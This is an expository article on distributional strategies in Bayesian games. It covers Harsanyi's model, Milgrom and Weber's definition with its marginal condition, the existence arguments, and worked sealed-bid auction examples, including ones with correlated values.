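# Distributional strategies in Bayesian games

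## Games with private observations, and strategies as functions

A distributional strategy describes how a player behaves in a game where each player privately learns something before acting. The usual description is a function that assigns an action to each thing the player might learn. A distributional strategy is instead a single probability distribution over pairs, each made up of something the player might learn and an action. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber introduced the idea in 1985, in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, and used it to prove that a large class of these games have equilibria. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, use it to compute bidding strategies, including some for auctions whose equilibrium nobody had worked out before.

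The reasons for no longer defining strategies as functions are technical, and understanding them requires the ordinary theory, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi.

### Harsanyi's lottery

A game has incomplete information when some player lacks full knowledge of its rules, including the payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gave the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, since those beliefs affect firm 2's price, and so on indefinitely. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress.

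Harsanyi dealt with this by adding a lottery before play begins. Chance draws everything the players are unsure of from one probability distribution that they all know, and shows each player only part of the result. The players then know the rules and are unsure only of how the draw came out. Each player's beliefs about the others follow from the common distribution by conditioning on what that player has seen. This assumes that the players' beliefs can all come from a single distribution. Some combinations of beliefs cannot, and Harsanyi had to treat those separately.

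The resulting object, a Bayesian game, has five parts:

- a finite set of players $1,\dots,n$;
- for each player $i$, a set $O_i$ of possible observations (the literature also says "types" or "signals");
- a prior $F$, the commonly known probability distribution from which chance draws the whole list of observations $(o_1,\dots,o_n)$;
- for each player, a set $A_i$ of actions;
- for each player, a payoff $u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_n)$.

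Chance draws the observations, each player sees only their own, and all players then act simultaneously and receive their payoffs. A player's payoff may depend on other players' observations, as when one oil company's survey contains information about a tract's value to its rival. A pure strategy for player $i$ is a function $\beta_i$ from the set of possible observations $O_i$ to the set of available actions $A_i$. Harsanyi interpreted this function as a conditional statement of what the player would do for each possible observation.

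Another example is a small auction in which two bidders submit sealed bids for one object. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The object is worth 0, 2 or 4 to each bidder, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the two values are independent. Each bidder observes only their own value. The legal bids are 0, 1 and 2, and in a tie each bidder gets half the prize and pays half their bid. A bidder with value $o$ who bids $b$ therefore gets $o-b$ for winning, $\tfrac12(o-b)$ for tying and 0 for losing. A pure strategy lists one bid for each of the three values, in increasing order of value, so there are $3^3=27$ pure strategies. For example, $(0,1,2)$ is the strategy of bidding half the value.

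### The probability behind it

A probability measure is a rule that assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, gives 1 to the event that something or other happens, and adds up over events that exclude one another. On a finite set it is just a list of weights. A joint distribution is a probability measure on pairs (or longer lists). The prior of the small auction is one:

| | other's value 0 | other's value 2 | other's value 4 | row total |
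|---|---|---|---|---|
| **own value 0** | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| **own value 2** | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **own value 4** | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

The row totals, which sum over the other bidder's values, give the marginal distribution of the bidder's own value. Dividing a row by its total gives the conditional distribution of the other bidder's value given the bidder's own. Here every row gives the same conditional distribution, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, because the values are independent.

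Different joint distributions can have the same marginals. Suppose the diagonal of the table instead has weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and every other entry is zero, so that the two bidders always have the same value. The row and column totals do not change, but a bidder with value 4 now knows that the other bidder also has value 4.

When observations fill a continuum, a list of weights cannot generally describe their distribution, because every single point may have probability zero. Such a distribution is called atomless. It may instead be described by a density, a function whose integral over a region is the region's probability. For example, two independent values, each uniform on $[0,1]$, have joint density 1 on the unit square. Not every joint distribution has a density. If the two uniform values always coincide, all the probability lies on the diagonal of the square, which has area zero, and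 every function integrates to 0 over a set of zero area.

Conditioning also needs more care. Harsanyi wrote the conditional distribution as the joint divided by the marginal, and pointed out that this formula has no clear meaning where the marginal is zero. Writing the joint as the marginal times the conditional always makes sense.

When observations form a continuum, probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, which here are the intervals and the sets built from them by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A pure strategy must therefore also be such that, for every measurable set of actions, the observations that lead to it form a measurable set. Otherwise the probability that the player bids more than 1, for example, might be undefined.

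### Best responses and equilibrium

Before the draw, player $i$'s expected payoff from a profile of pure strategies is the average over the prior,

$$U_i(\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n)=\int u_i\big(\beta_1(o_1),\dots,\beta_n(o_n);\,o_1,\dots,o_n\big)\,dF(o_1,\dots,o_n),$$

with a sum in place of the integral if the game is finite. Economists call this the ex-ante payoff. After seeing $o_i$ the player cares about the interim payoff, the same average taken under the conditional distribution given $o_i$. A best response is a strategy that maximises $U_i$ against what the others do, and a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a profile $\beta^*$ in which everyone plays one:

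$$U_i(\beta_i^*,\beta_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;U_i(\beta_i,\beta_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } \beta_i,$$

where $\beta_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$.

In the small auction, suppose the opponent plays $(0,1,2)$. The opponent's bid is then 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. Counting a tie as half a win, a bid of 0 wins with probability 1/8, a bid of 1 with probability 1/2, and a bid of 2 with probability 7/8. Multiplying by $o-b$ gives the interim payoffs:

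| own value | bid 0 | bid 1 | bid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −1/2 | −7/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | **1/2** | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3/2 | **7/4** |

The best bids are 0, 1 and 2, so bidding half the value is the best response to itself, and both bidders doing so is an equilibrium. Each bidder's ex-ante payoff is $\tfrac14\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac74=\tfrac{11}{16}$.

It hardly matters whether a player optimises before or after the draw. In the last sum, the ex-ante payoff is a weighted average of the interim payoffs, and a pure strategy can set the bid for each value separately, so the average is largest exactly when each interim payoff with positive weight is largest. With a continuum of observations, a strategy that is optimal ex ante can still be suboptimal on a set of observations of probability zero. Harsanyi's sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian"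 Players Part II*, shows that every Nash equilibrium of the lottery game is an equilibrium of the original situation, and vice versa. It also warns that analysing a cooperative game from ex-ante payoffs alone can badly misrepresent the situation, because real players commit themselves only after learning their observations.

The timing does matter for approximate equilibria. An epsilon-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than epsilon by changing strategy alone. Suppose bidder 1 plays $(0,1,1)$, bidding too low with a value of 4, while bidder 2 keeps to $(0,1,2)$. With a value of 4, bidder 1 gives up $\tfrac74-\tfrac32=\tfrac14$. That value comes up a quarter of the time, so the mistake lowers bidder 1's ex-ante expected payoff by 1/16. Bidder 2 still has no better reply than $(0,1,2)$. The pair is therefore a 1/16-equilibrium ex ante, although bidder 1 could gain 1/4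 by changing the bid after learning that the value is 4. Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, call the ex-ante notion a Harsanyi epsilon-equilibrium and the interim one a Bayesian epsilon-equilibrium. Every Bayesian epsilon-equilibrium is also a Harsanyi epsilon-equilibrium, but the converse fails. Milgrom and Weber's existence theorem concerns the ex-ante notion.

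The auction has a continuous version. Let the values be independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and allow any bid in $[0,1]$. Suppose the opponent bids half their value. A bid $b$ of at most 1/2 then wins whenever the opponent's value is below $2b$, which has probability $2b$, and the interim payoff is

$$2b\,(o-b)=2ob-2b^2.$$

Setting the derivative $2o-4b$ to zero gives $b=o/2$. A bid of 1/2 already wins for certain, so bidding more only raises the price. Ties have probability zero, so they don't affect the calculation. Bidding half one's value is therefore a best response to an opponent who does the same. *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, derives this result in the same way.

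### The trouble with sets of functions

Both equilibria above came from guessing the answer and checking it, which a general proof can't rely on. When there are finitely many players, observations and actions, Harsanyi could use John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. One way to see why the theorem applies, which Harsanyi credits to Reinhard Selten, is to treat each possible observation of each player as a separate player. The small auction then becomes a finite game with six players.

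With a continuum of observations the trick gives infinitely many players, so Nash's theorem no longer applies. Hellman and Levy point out in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* that such games arise readily, because profits, points in time and accumulated resources are all continuous quantities.

The natural way to prove that an equilibrium exists is to apply the argument behind Nash's theorem to the strategies themselves. The argument uses a map that takes each profile of strategies to the set of best responses against it. A fixed point of this map, meaning a profile that belongs to its own set of best responses, is an equilibrium. Fixed-point theorems like Shizuo Kakutani's guarantee one if the set of strategies is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact (roughly, every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member), the sets of best responses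 are convex and nonempty, and the map satisfies a continuity condition. The set of pure strategies is neither convex nor compact.

The set of best responses need not be convex, as the small auction shows. Against an opponent who always bids 0, a bidder with value 2 has an expected payoff of 1 from either bid, since bidding 0 ties and bidding 1 wins for certain. The best bid is 0 with value 0 and 1 with value 4. There are therefore exactly two best responses, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, where the entries are the bids at values 0, 2 and 4. Their midpoint, $(0,\tfrac{1}{2},1)$, is not a strategy because one half is not a legal bid.

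If every bid in an interval is allowed, the average of two strategies is also a strategy, but its payoff need not be the average of their payoffs. In the continuous auction, suppose the opponent bids half their value, and compare a bidder who always bids 0 with one who always bids 1/2. The first never wins, and the second always wins and gets $o-\tfrac12$, so both earn zero on average, as does a coin toss between the two strategies. Always bidding 1/4, the average of the two, wins half the time and earns 1/8 on average. Averaging bids therefore does not help a proof that needs mixtures of best responses to be best responses.

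Compactness fails because functions can oscillate. Suppose a bidder divides $[0,1]$ into $2^n$ equal strips and bids 0 when their value is in the first strip, 1/2 in the second, 0 in the third and so on. Against an opponent who bids half their value, this earns 1/8 with two strips, 1/16 with four and 1/32 with eight. The payoff tends to zero, which is what a coin toss between the two bids would earn. However many strips there are, the opponent faces a bid of 0 half the time and a bid of 1/2 half the time.

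As functions, though, the strategies do not converge, even along a subsequence, because any two of them disagree on exactly half of all values. A limit would have to bid 1/2 on half of every interval, however short. No measurable function does that, because around almost every point, a measurable set fills either nearly all or nearly none of a small enough interval. The sequence approaches a coin toss that ignores the value, which is not a pure strategy.

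### Aumann's measurability problem

Because the missing limit is a randomised strategy, a natural way to include it is to let players choose a function at random. In the small auction, a player would assign a probability to each of the 27 possible lists of bids. With a continuum of observations, the player would need a probability measure on a set of functions, and the game theorist Robert Aumann found an obstacle in this case.

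Computing the expected payoff of a randomly chosen function $f$ requires averaging over both $f$ and the observation $o$. The action $f(o)$ must therefore be a measurable function of the pair $(f,o)$, which requires a suitable family of measurable sets on the space of functions. Aumann proved in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* that no such family exists for the set of all measurable functions on $[0,1]$, even if the functions take only two values. Even the family of all sets of functions fails.

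The proof uses the fact that some measurable sets take more stages to build than others. We can build the measurable subsets of $[0,1]$ by starting from the intervals with rational endpoints and allowing complements and countable unions at each stage. Every measurable subset appears at some countable stage, but no single countable stage includes them all. Now let the actions be 0 and 1, and suppose the set of pairs $(f,o)$ with $f(o)=1$ were measurable. It would then appear at some countable stage of a similar construction, which starts from rectangles whose sides in $[0,1]$ are intervals with rational endpoints. For any fixed $f$, the same steps applied to slices at $f$ build the set of observations at which $f$ plays 1, so this set appears by the same stage for every $f$. But every measurable subset of $[0,1]$ is the set where some measurable $f$ plays 1, so that one stage would include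 them all, which is a contradiction.

Players can randomise over a smaller class of functions whose complexity has a common bound, and Aumann showed that only such classes allow it. The continuous functions are one example, but they are useless for an auction with a finite list of bids, because a continuous strategy on $[0,1]$ must then bid the same amount at every value. Richer classes include strategies that jump, but anyone who restricts players to such a class must still show that no player would gain by using a strategy outside it.

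Aumann later avoided this problem by having the player draw a number $x$, instead of a function, from a fixed lottery such as the uniform one on $[0,1]$. The player then plays $m(x,o)$, where $m$ is jointly measurable in both arguments, so expected payoffs are well defined. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) adopts this approach for its own definitions. But many functions $m$ describe the same behaviour, since replacing $x$ by $1-x$ changes $m$ without changing what the player does. These functions can also still oscillate in $o$. Expected payoffs and the situation the other players face depend only on how often each action occurs with each observation. Milgrom and Weber defined the strategy as this joint distribution.

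## What a distributional strategy is, and why its marginal is fixed

Write $F_i$ for the marginal distribution of player $i$'s observation under the prior. A distributional strategy for player $i$ is a probability measure $\sigma_i$ on the set $O_i\times A_i$ of observation-action pairs that satisfies

$$\sigma_i(O\times A_i)=F_i(O)\quad\text{for every measurable set } O\subseteq O_i.$$

The set $O\times A_i$ contains every pair whose observation lies in $O$, whatever the action. This equation, the marginal condition, requires each set of observations to have the same probability as under the prior. The player can choose how to spread the probability of each observation over the actions, but cannot change that probability.

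The definition of a distributional strategy places few restrictions on the sets of observations and actions. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2018), in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, allow any set of observations with a family of measurable subsets. They require the actions to form a compact metric space, meaning a compact set with a distance between its points. The actions could be a closed, bounded interval of bids or any finite list.

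The idea came from a puzzle about limits that Weber recalls in *Bob Weber's Memories*. At a 1979 seminar on the war of attrition, a contest in which rivals pay to hold out until one gives up, the speaker presented a pure equilibrium for the case where each rival privately knows what the prize is worth to them, and a randomised one for the case where the prize has a common value. Weber suspected that the pure equilibria should approach the randomised one as the range of private values shrank to a single point. They can't converge as functions, because ever smaller differences in value have to produce the same wide spread of stopping times, so the graph becomes vertical. But the joint distributions of value and stopping time can converge, to a distribution with all its probability at one value and still spread over the stopping times.

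### The small auction as a matrix

On finite sets the measure is a table of weights. In the small auction, with its three values and three legal bids, a distributional strategy is a 3 × 3 matrix of nonnegative numbers whose rows sum to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the probabilities of the values 0, 2 and 4. Bidding half the value looks like this:

| | bid 0 | bid 1 | bid 2 | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
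| **value 0** | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **value 2** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **value 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The 1/2 in the middle is the probability that the bidder has value 2 and bids 1. If the bidder instead tosses a fair coin to choose between bidding 0 and 1 whenever the value is 2, the middle row is 1/4, 1/4, 0.

Multiplying the probability of each value by the probability of each bid given that value turns a behavioural strategy into a matrix. Dividing each row by its total recovers the behavioural strategy. For example, dividing the row 1/4, 1/4, 0 by its total of 1/2 gives 1/2, 1/2, 0, which is the coin toss again.

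The column totals can vary within the limits set by the rows. They give the distribution of the bidder's bids, which is all a rival needs to know about the bidder's strategy in this auction. A comparison of two such distributions started Weber's collaboration with Milgrom. Weber and a colleague at Yale had solved a first-price common-value auction in which one of the two bidders knew strictly more than the other. Weber found it interesting that the two bidders' equilibrium strategies generated the same distribution of bids.

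An outsider with records of many auctions could estimate the whole matrix, or only the column totals if the values never became known. In the same spirit, the abstract of *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* describes the paper's point of view as emphasising the empirical predictions of game-theoretic models.

### From rules to measures, and back again

With a continuum of observations, the step from a rule to a measure is still easy. A behavioural strategy assigns to each observation $o$ a probability distribution $\beta_i(\cdot\,|\,o)$ over actions, and $\beta_i(A\,|\,o)$ has to be a measurable function of $o$ for each measurable set $A$ of actions. The corresponding measure is

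$$\sigma_i(O\times A)=\int_O \beta_i(A\,|\,o)\,dF_i(o).$$

These values for all rectangles $O\times A$ determine $\sigma_i$ on every measurable set of pairs. The marginal condition holds because when $A=A_i$, we have $\beta_i(A_i\,|\,o)=1$ and the integral is $F_i(O)$.

A pure strategy is the case in which $\beta_i(A\,|\,o)$ is 1 when the chosen action lies in $A$ and 0 otherwise, so that

$$\sigma_i(O\times A)=F_i\big(\{o\in O:\beta_i(o)\in A\}\big).$$

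In the continuous auction, where values are uniform on $[0,1]$, bidding half the value puts all the probability on the line $b=o/2$. For example, the probability that the value lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the bid is at most 0.3 is the length of the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which is 0.2.

The oscillating strategies, which had no limit among the functions, now have one. Recall the bidder who divides $[0,1]$ into $2^n$ strips and bids 0 and 1/2 in alternate strips. For any interval $O$ of values, the probability of a value in $O$ together with a bid of 0 differs from half the length of $O$ by at most half a strip's width. As the strips narrow, it approaches

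$$\sigma(O\times\{0\})=\sigma(O\times\{\tfrac12\})=\tfrac12\,F_i(O).$$

The two parts add up to $F_i(O)$, so the limit satisfies the marginal condition. It is the coin toss that ignores the value.

Recovering a rule from a measure is harder, because each observation may have probability zero, and we cannot divide by a row total of zero. Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras (2021), in *Constrained school choice with incomplete information*, show how to do it for a game in which each student submits a short list of schools. Each student privately knows their own type, which determines how much they value each school and how the schools score them. Their argument, given below, works for any finite set of actions.

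1. Fix one action $a$ and consider how the probability $\sigma_i(O\times\{a\})$ varies with $O$. It is never larger than $F_i(O)$, so it is zero wherever $F_i(O)$ is zero.
2. The Radon–Nikodym theorem covers exactly this situation. It provides a measurable function $p(o,a)$ such that $\sigma_i(O\times\{a\})=\int_O p(o,a)\,dF_i(o)$ for every $O$. This function takes the place of the quotient.
3. Adding up over all the actions gives $\int_O\sum_a p(o,a)\,dF_i(o)=F_i(O)$ for every $O$. That forces $\sum_a p(o,a)=1$, except possibly on a set of observations of probability zero.
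4. On the exceptional set, let the player do anything. The function $p$ is now a behavioural strategy, and it reproduces $\sigma_i$.

For the coin toss above, $p$ equals 1/2 for each of the two bids at every value.

If the actions also form a continuum, there are uncountably many sets of actions, each with its own exceptional set of observations. Each exceptional set has probability zero, but together they can cover every observation. For bids in $[0,1]$, the solution is to apply the theorem only to the intervals $[0,q]$ with $q$ rational. There are countably many of these, so their exceptional sets together still have probability zero. For every other observation, the probability of bidding at most $q$ never decreases as $q$ increases, and these probabilities determine a full distribution of bids. Similar arguments work in any compact metric space. The result is a regular conditional probability,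 and Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean rely on its existence to pass from distributional strategies to behavioural ones.

Splitting a joint measure into a marginal and a conditional rule is called disintegration. Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, call two rules "versions" of each other if they agree everywhere except on a set of observations with probability zero. All versions give the same joint measure. For example, a bidder who bids half the value except at exactly 1/3, where they bid 1, has the same distributional strategy as one who always bids half.

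### What the matrix is worth

Suppose the opponent in the small auction bids half their value. Bichler and colleagues, whose algorithm learns matrices of this kind, write a bidder's expected payoff as a sum over pairs of cells, one from each bidder's matrix. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two matrices, Bichler and colleagues' formula for independent values is

$$U_1(s_1,s_2)=\sum_{o,\,b}s_1(o,b)\,c_1(o,b),\qquad c_1(o,b)=\sum_{o',\,b'}u_1(b,b';\,o)\,s_2(o',b').$$

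The number $c_1(o,b)$ is the bidder's average payoff from bidding $b$ with value $o$. It depends on the opponent's matrix but not on the bidder's own.

Bidder 1's interim payoff $c_1(o,b)$ is the probability of winning times $o-b$. The opponent's value affects it only through the opponent's bid, so the column totals of $s_2$ are enough to calculate it. These totals are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which give the same winning probabilities as before: 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8 for bids of 0, 1 and 2. Each cell of the table shows $c_1(o,b)$ times the row total, which is what the row contributes to bidder 1's expected payoff if all its weight is in that cell.

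| | bid 0, wins 1/8 | bid 1, wins 1/2 | bid 2, wins 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **value 0, weight 1/4** | 1/4 × 0 = **0** | 1/4 × (−1/2) = −0.125 | 1/4 × (−7/4) = −0.4375 |
| **value 2, weight 1/2** | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125 | 1/2 × 1/2 = **0.25** | 1/2 × 0 = 0 |
| **value 4, weight 1/4** | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 | 1/4 × 3/2 = 0.375 | 1/4 × 7/4 = **0.4375** |

Each row has a fixed amount of weight, so the bidder does best by putting all of it in the row's best cell. This gives the matrix for bidding half the value, and the bidder earns 0.6875 in total, the 11/16 found earlier. Any other matrix does worse, because moving weight out of a best cell lowers the payoff. For example, a bidder who spreads each row's weight evenly over the three bids earns the average of each row, or 0.25 in total.

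### A bidder who chooses their own luck

Without the marginal condition, the bidder could use any nonnegative 3 × 3 matrix whose entries sum to 1. The weight on each value would no longer be fixed, so the bidder could put all of it on value 4 and bid 2, where $c_1$ is largest, at 7/4. This would be worth 1.75, more than two and a half times the true best of 0.6875 with the marginal condition.

This matrix describes a bidder whose value is always 4. But the value is 4 only a quarter of the time, whatever the bidder does. The calculation treated the value as something the bidder chooses along with the bid. The marginal condition rules this out by requiring the bottom row to sum to 1/4. Every matrix that satisfies the condition comes from a behavioural strategy, which can be found by dividing each row by its total.

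If both bidders could choose the probabilities of their own values, both would put all the probability on value 4 and bid 2. They would tie every time and earn 1 each on average, and neither could gain by changing strategy. An analyst who left out the marginal condition would therefore predict that the object always sells for 2. When values follow their actual distribution and both bidders bid half their values, the winning bid is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/16, 1/2 and 7/16, so the average price is 1.375.

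With a continuum of observations it matters that the condition covers *every* measurable set $O$. Suppose it covered only the two halves of $[0,1]$, so that a bidder's value had to fall in each half with probability 1/2 but could lie anywhere within it. Against an opponent who bids half their value, a bidder with value $o$ can earn at most $o^2/2$. The bidder would therefore arrange to have the value 1/2 half the time and the value 1 the other half, and would earn

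$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{5}{16}\approx 0.31.$$

The true best response earns the average of $o^2/2$ over the uniform distribution, which is 1/6, or about 0.17. Checking more and smaller intervals would shrink the gap, but any finite number could still leave one.

*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) calls the same condition "prior consistency" and imposes it on a joint distribution over all players' types and actions. The paper uses the condition to define equilibria in which the players receive correlated recommendations about what to bid.

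### Mixtures of strategies

The set of pure strategies failed to be convex. The set of distributional strategies is convex, and the proof takes one line. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ both satisfy the marginal condition and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\lambda\,\sigma(O\times A_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\tau(O\times A_i)=\lambda F_i(O)+(1-\lambda)F_i(O)=F_i(O).$$

A mixture of two distributional strategies is also a distributional strategy, because both have the same fixed marginal. In the small auction, the ways to split a row total of 1/4 among three bids form a triangle with one corner for each bid, and the other two rows also give triangles. Choosing a matrix with the right row totals means choosing a point in each of the three triangles. The corners of the whole set are the 27 pure strategies, and every other matrix in the set is a mixture of them.

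Expected payoff is linear in a player's own strategy. For any number of players it has the form

$$U_i(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)=\int c_i(o_i,a_i)\,d\sigma_i(o_i,a_i),$$

where $c_i$ depends only on the other players' strategies. Integrating a fixed function against a mixture of two measures gives the same mixture of the two integrals, so

$$U_i\big(\lambda\sigma_i+(1-\lambda)\tau_i,\,\sigma_{-i}\big)=\lambda\,U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})+(1-\lambda)\,U_i(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

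This solves the earlier problem with best responses. Averaging the bids of $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, the two pure best responses to an opponent who always bids 0, gave a bid that is not allowed. Averaging their matrices instead gives the rows 1/4, 0, 0, then 1/4, 1/4, 0, then 0, 1/4, 0. This is a valid strategy, in which the bidder tosses a coin when the value is 2. Both pure strategies are worth 1.25 against this opponent, so the mixture is too. In general, any mixture of best responses is a best response, so the set of best responses is convex.

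Likewise, in the continuous auction, the average of always bidding 0 and always bidding 1/2 is now a coin toss between the two bids rather than a bid of 1/4. The coin toss earns zero, as both of those strategies do.

A player's payoff is linear in their own strategy only while the other players' strategies are fixed. Suppose both bidders in the small auction switch from bidding half their value to always bidding 0. Each bidder's payoff rises from 0.6875 to 1. If each bidder instead uses the half-and-half mixture of the two matrices, four combinations of strategies are equally likely. A bidder earns 0.6875, 1, 0.25 and 1 in these combinations, an average of about 0.73. If payoffs were linear in both strategies at once, each bidder would earn about 0.84, halfway between 0.6875 and 1.

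Linearity also means that finding a best response on a finite grid is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

### When observations are correlated

The formula for $U_1$ above multiplies the entries of the two matrices. The product is the right probability only if the bidders' values are independent. Consider a version of the auction in which each bidder's value is either 2 or 4 and the two tend to agree:

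| | other's value 2 | other's value 4 | row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **own value 2** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **own value 4** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each bidder's matrix now has two rows, each summing to 0.5. The marginal condition involves only the bidder's own values, so it doesn't reflect the correlation, which must enter through the payoff formula.

The derivation starts from the order of play. Chance draws the pair of values with probability $F(o_1,o_2)$, and each bidder then randomises separately according to their own behavioural strategy. The probability of any particular combination is therefore

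$$F(o_1,o_2)\,\beta_1(b_1|o_1)\,\beta_2(b_2|o_2).$$

Each conditional probability is a matrix entry divided by its row total, so that $\beta_j(b_j|o_j)=s_j(o_j,b_j)/F_j(o_j)$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{F(o_1,o_2)}{F_1(o_1)\,F_2(o_2)}\;s_1(o_1,b_1)\,s_2(o_2,b_2).$$

The formula still contains the product of the matrix entries, but now multiplies it by a weight. The weight is the probability that the two values occur together, divided by the probability that they would if they were independent. Here, each pair would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under independence, so pairs with equal values get the weight 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and pairs with different values get 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. If the values are independent, every weight is 1 and the formula is the same as the old one.

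Suppose both bidders bid half their value, so that value 2 bids 1 and value 4 bids 2. Every nonzero matrix entry is 0.5, and bidder 1's expected payoff has one term for each pair of values:

| values of bidders 1 and 2 | product of entries | weight | bidder 1's payoff | contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.5 (tie at 1) | 0.2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 (loses) | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2 (wins at 2) | 0.2 |
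| 4 and 4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1 (tie at 2) | 0.4 |

The total is 0.8. Leaving out the weights would give 0.875, the payoff with independent values. Correlation lowers the bidder's payoff because a bidder with value 4 usually faces an opponent who also has value 4, and so wins outright less often.

Bidding half one's value is still a best response. With value 2, bids of 0, 1 and 2 earn 0, 0.4 and 0. With value 4, the same bids earn 0, 0.3 and 1.2.

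*Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) explains a bidder's payoff using another way to get these numbers. The other bidders' values are drawn from their conditional distribution given the bidder's own value, and their bids are then drawn from their strategies. This agrees with the weighted formula because the weight times the other bidder's marginal probability is the conditional probability. For a bidder with value 4, the probability that the other bidder also has value 4 is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.

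The general formula has the same shape. Suppose the prior has a density $f$ relative to the product of its marginals, so that $dF(o)=f(o)\,dF_1(o_1)\cdots dF_n(o_n)$. Each factor $dF_j(o_j)$ combines with player $j$'s behavioural strategy to make $d\sigma_j(o_j,a_j)$, and the expected payoff becomes

$$U_i(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)=\int u_i(a;o)\,f(o)\,d\sigma_1(o_1,a_1)\cdots d\sigma_n(o_n,a_n).$$

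On a finite grid, $f$ is the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the marginal probabilities, and Bichler and colleagues use this ratio to compute payoffs. The payoff is still linear in each player's own strategy because $f$ doesn't depend on any of the strategies.

The weights can also encode how chance draws the observations. Gimbert and colleagues draw the students' types without replacement, so no two students have the same type. With two students and three equally likely types, each ordered pair of different types has probability 1/6, compared with 1/9 under independent draws, so its weight is 1.5. A pair of equal types has weight 0.

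Sometimes the payoff depends on something that nobody observes, such as the amount of oil under a tract. The formula still applies, because averaging over the unobserved quantity leaves a payoff that depends only on actions and observations. Suppose a tract is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and each of two companies has a survey that is right with probability 3/4, with errors independent given the true value. If both surveys are favourable, the tract is worth 4 with probability 9/10, so its expected value is 3.6. The expected value is 2 if the surveys disagree and 0.4 if both are unfavourable. These numbers replace the unknown value in $u_i$. The weights in the formula are 1.25 when the surveys agree and 0.75 when they disagree. Weber recalls that he and Milgrom did the same in their joint work on auctions, after struggling with a model that kept the unobserved quantity explicit.

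Since no player can affect $f$, we can move it into the payoffs. Every strategy profile has the same expected payoffs in a game with correlated observations and payoffs $u_i$ as in the game with independent observations and payoffs $u_i\cdot f$. In the example with values 2 and 4, we can treat the two values as independent if we count a tie between two bidders with value 4 as worth 1.6 to each of them instead of 1. Kojevnikov and Song use a related device for players whose beliefs don't come from a common prior, replacing the game with one that has a common prior under which all the observations are independent.

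All of this requires the density $f$ to exist, which is the assumption of absolutely continuous information. The assumption always holds when there are finitely many possible observations, because a pair of values can't have positive probability if one of the values has probability zero. It fails when two bidders see the same continuous signal, because all the probability then lies on the diagonal of the square, as with the two uniform values that always coincide.

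Expected payoffs are still well defined in that case. They are averages over the prior of the payoffs that the behavioural strategies produce, and changing a player's rule on a set of observations of probability zero does not affect those averages. But the expected payoff can no longer be written as the integral of one fixed function against the product of the players' measures.

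## How it differs from mixed, behavioural and correlated strategies

Mixed and behavioural strategies contain details that a distributional strategy leaves out, so many different mixed or behavioural strategies can correspond to one distributional strategy. Many of these details don't affect any player's expected payoff.

### Two lotteries with the same matrix

A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies. In the small auction, where a pure strategy lists the bids at values 0, 2 and 4, imagine two bidders who each toss a coin before learning their value. One plays $(0,0,1)$ after heads and $(0,1,2)$ after tails. The other plays $(0,0,2)$ after heads and $(0,1,1)$ after tails. Both have this matrix:

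| | bid 0 | bid 1 | bid 2 | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **value 0** | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **value 2** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **value 4** | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The first bidder bids high at value 4 exactly when they would also have bid high at value 2, and the second exactly when they would not have. But a bidder has only one value in any auction, so this difference can't be observed in play. A mixed strategy here has 27 probabilities that sum to 1, so 26 are free, while a matrix has only six free numbers, two in each of its three rows.

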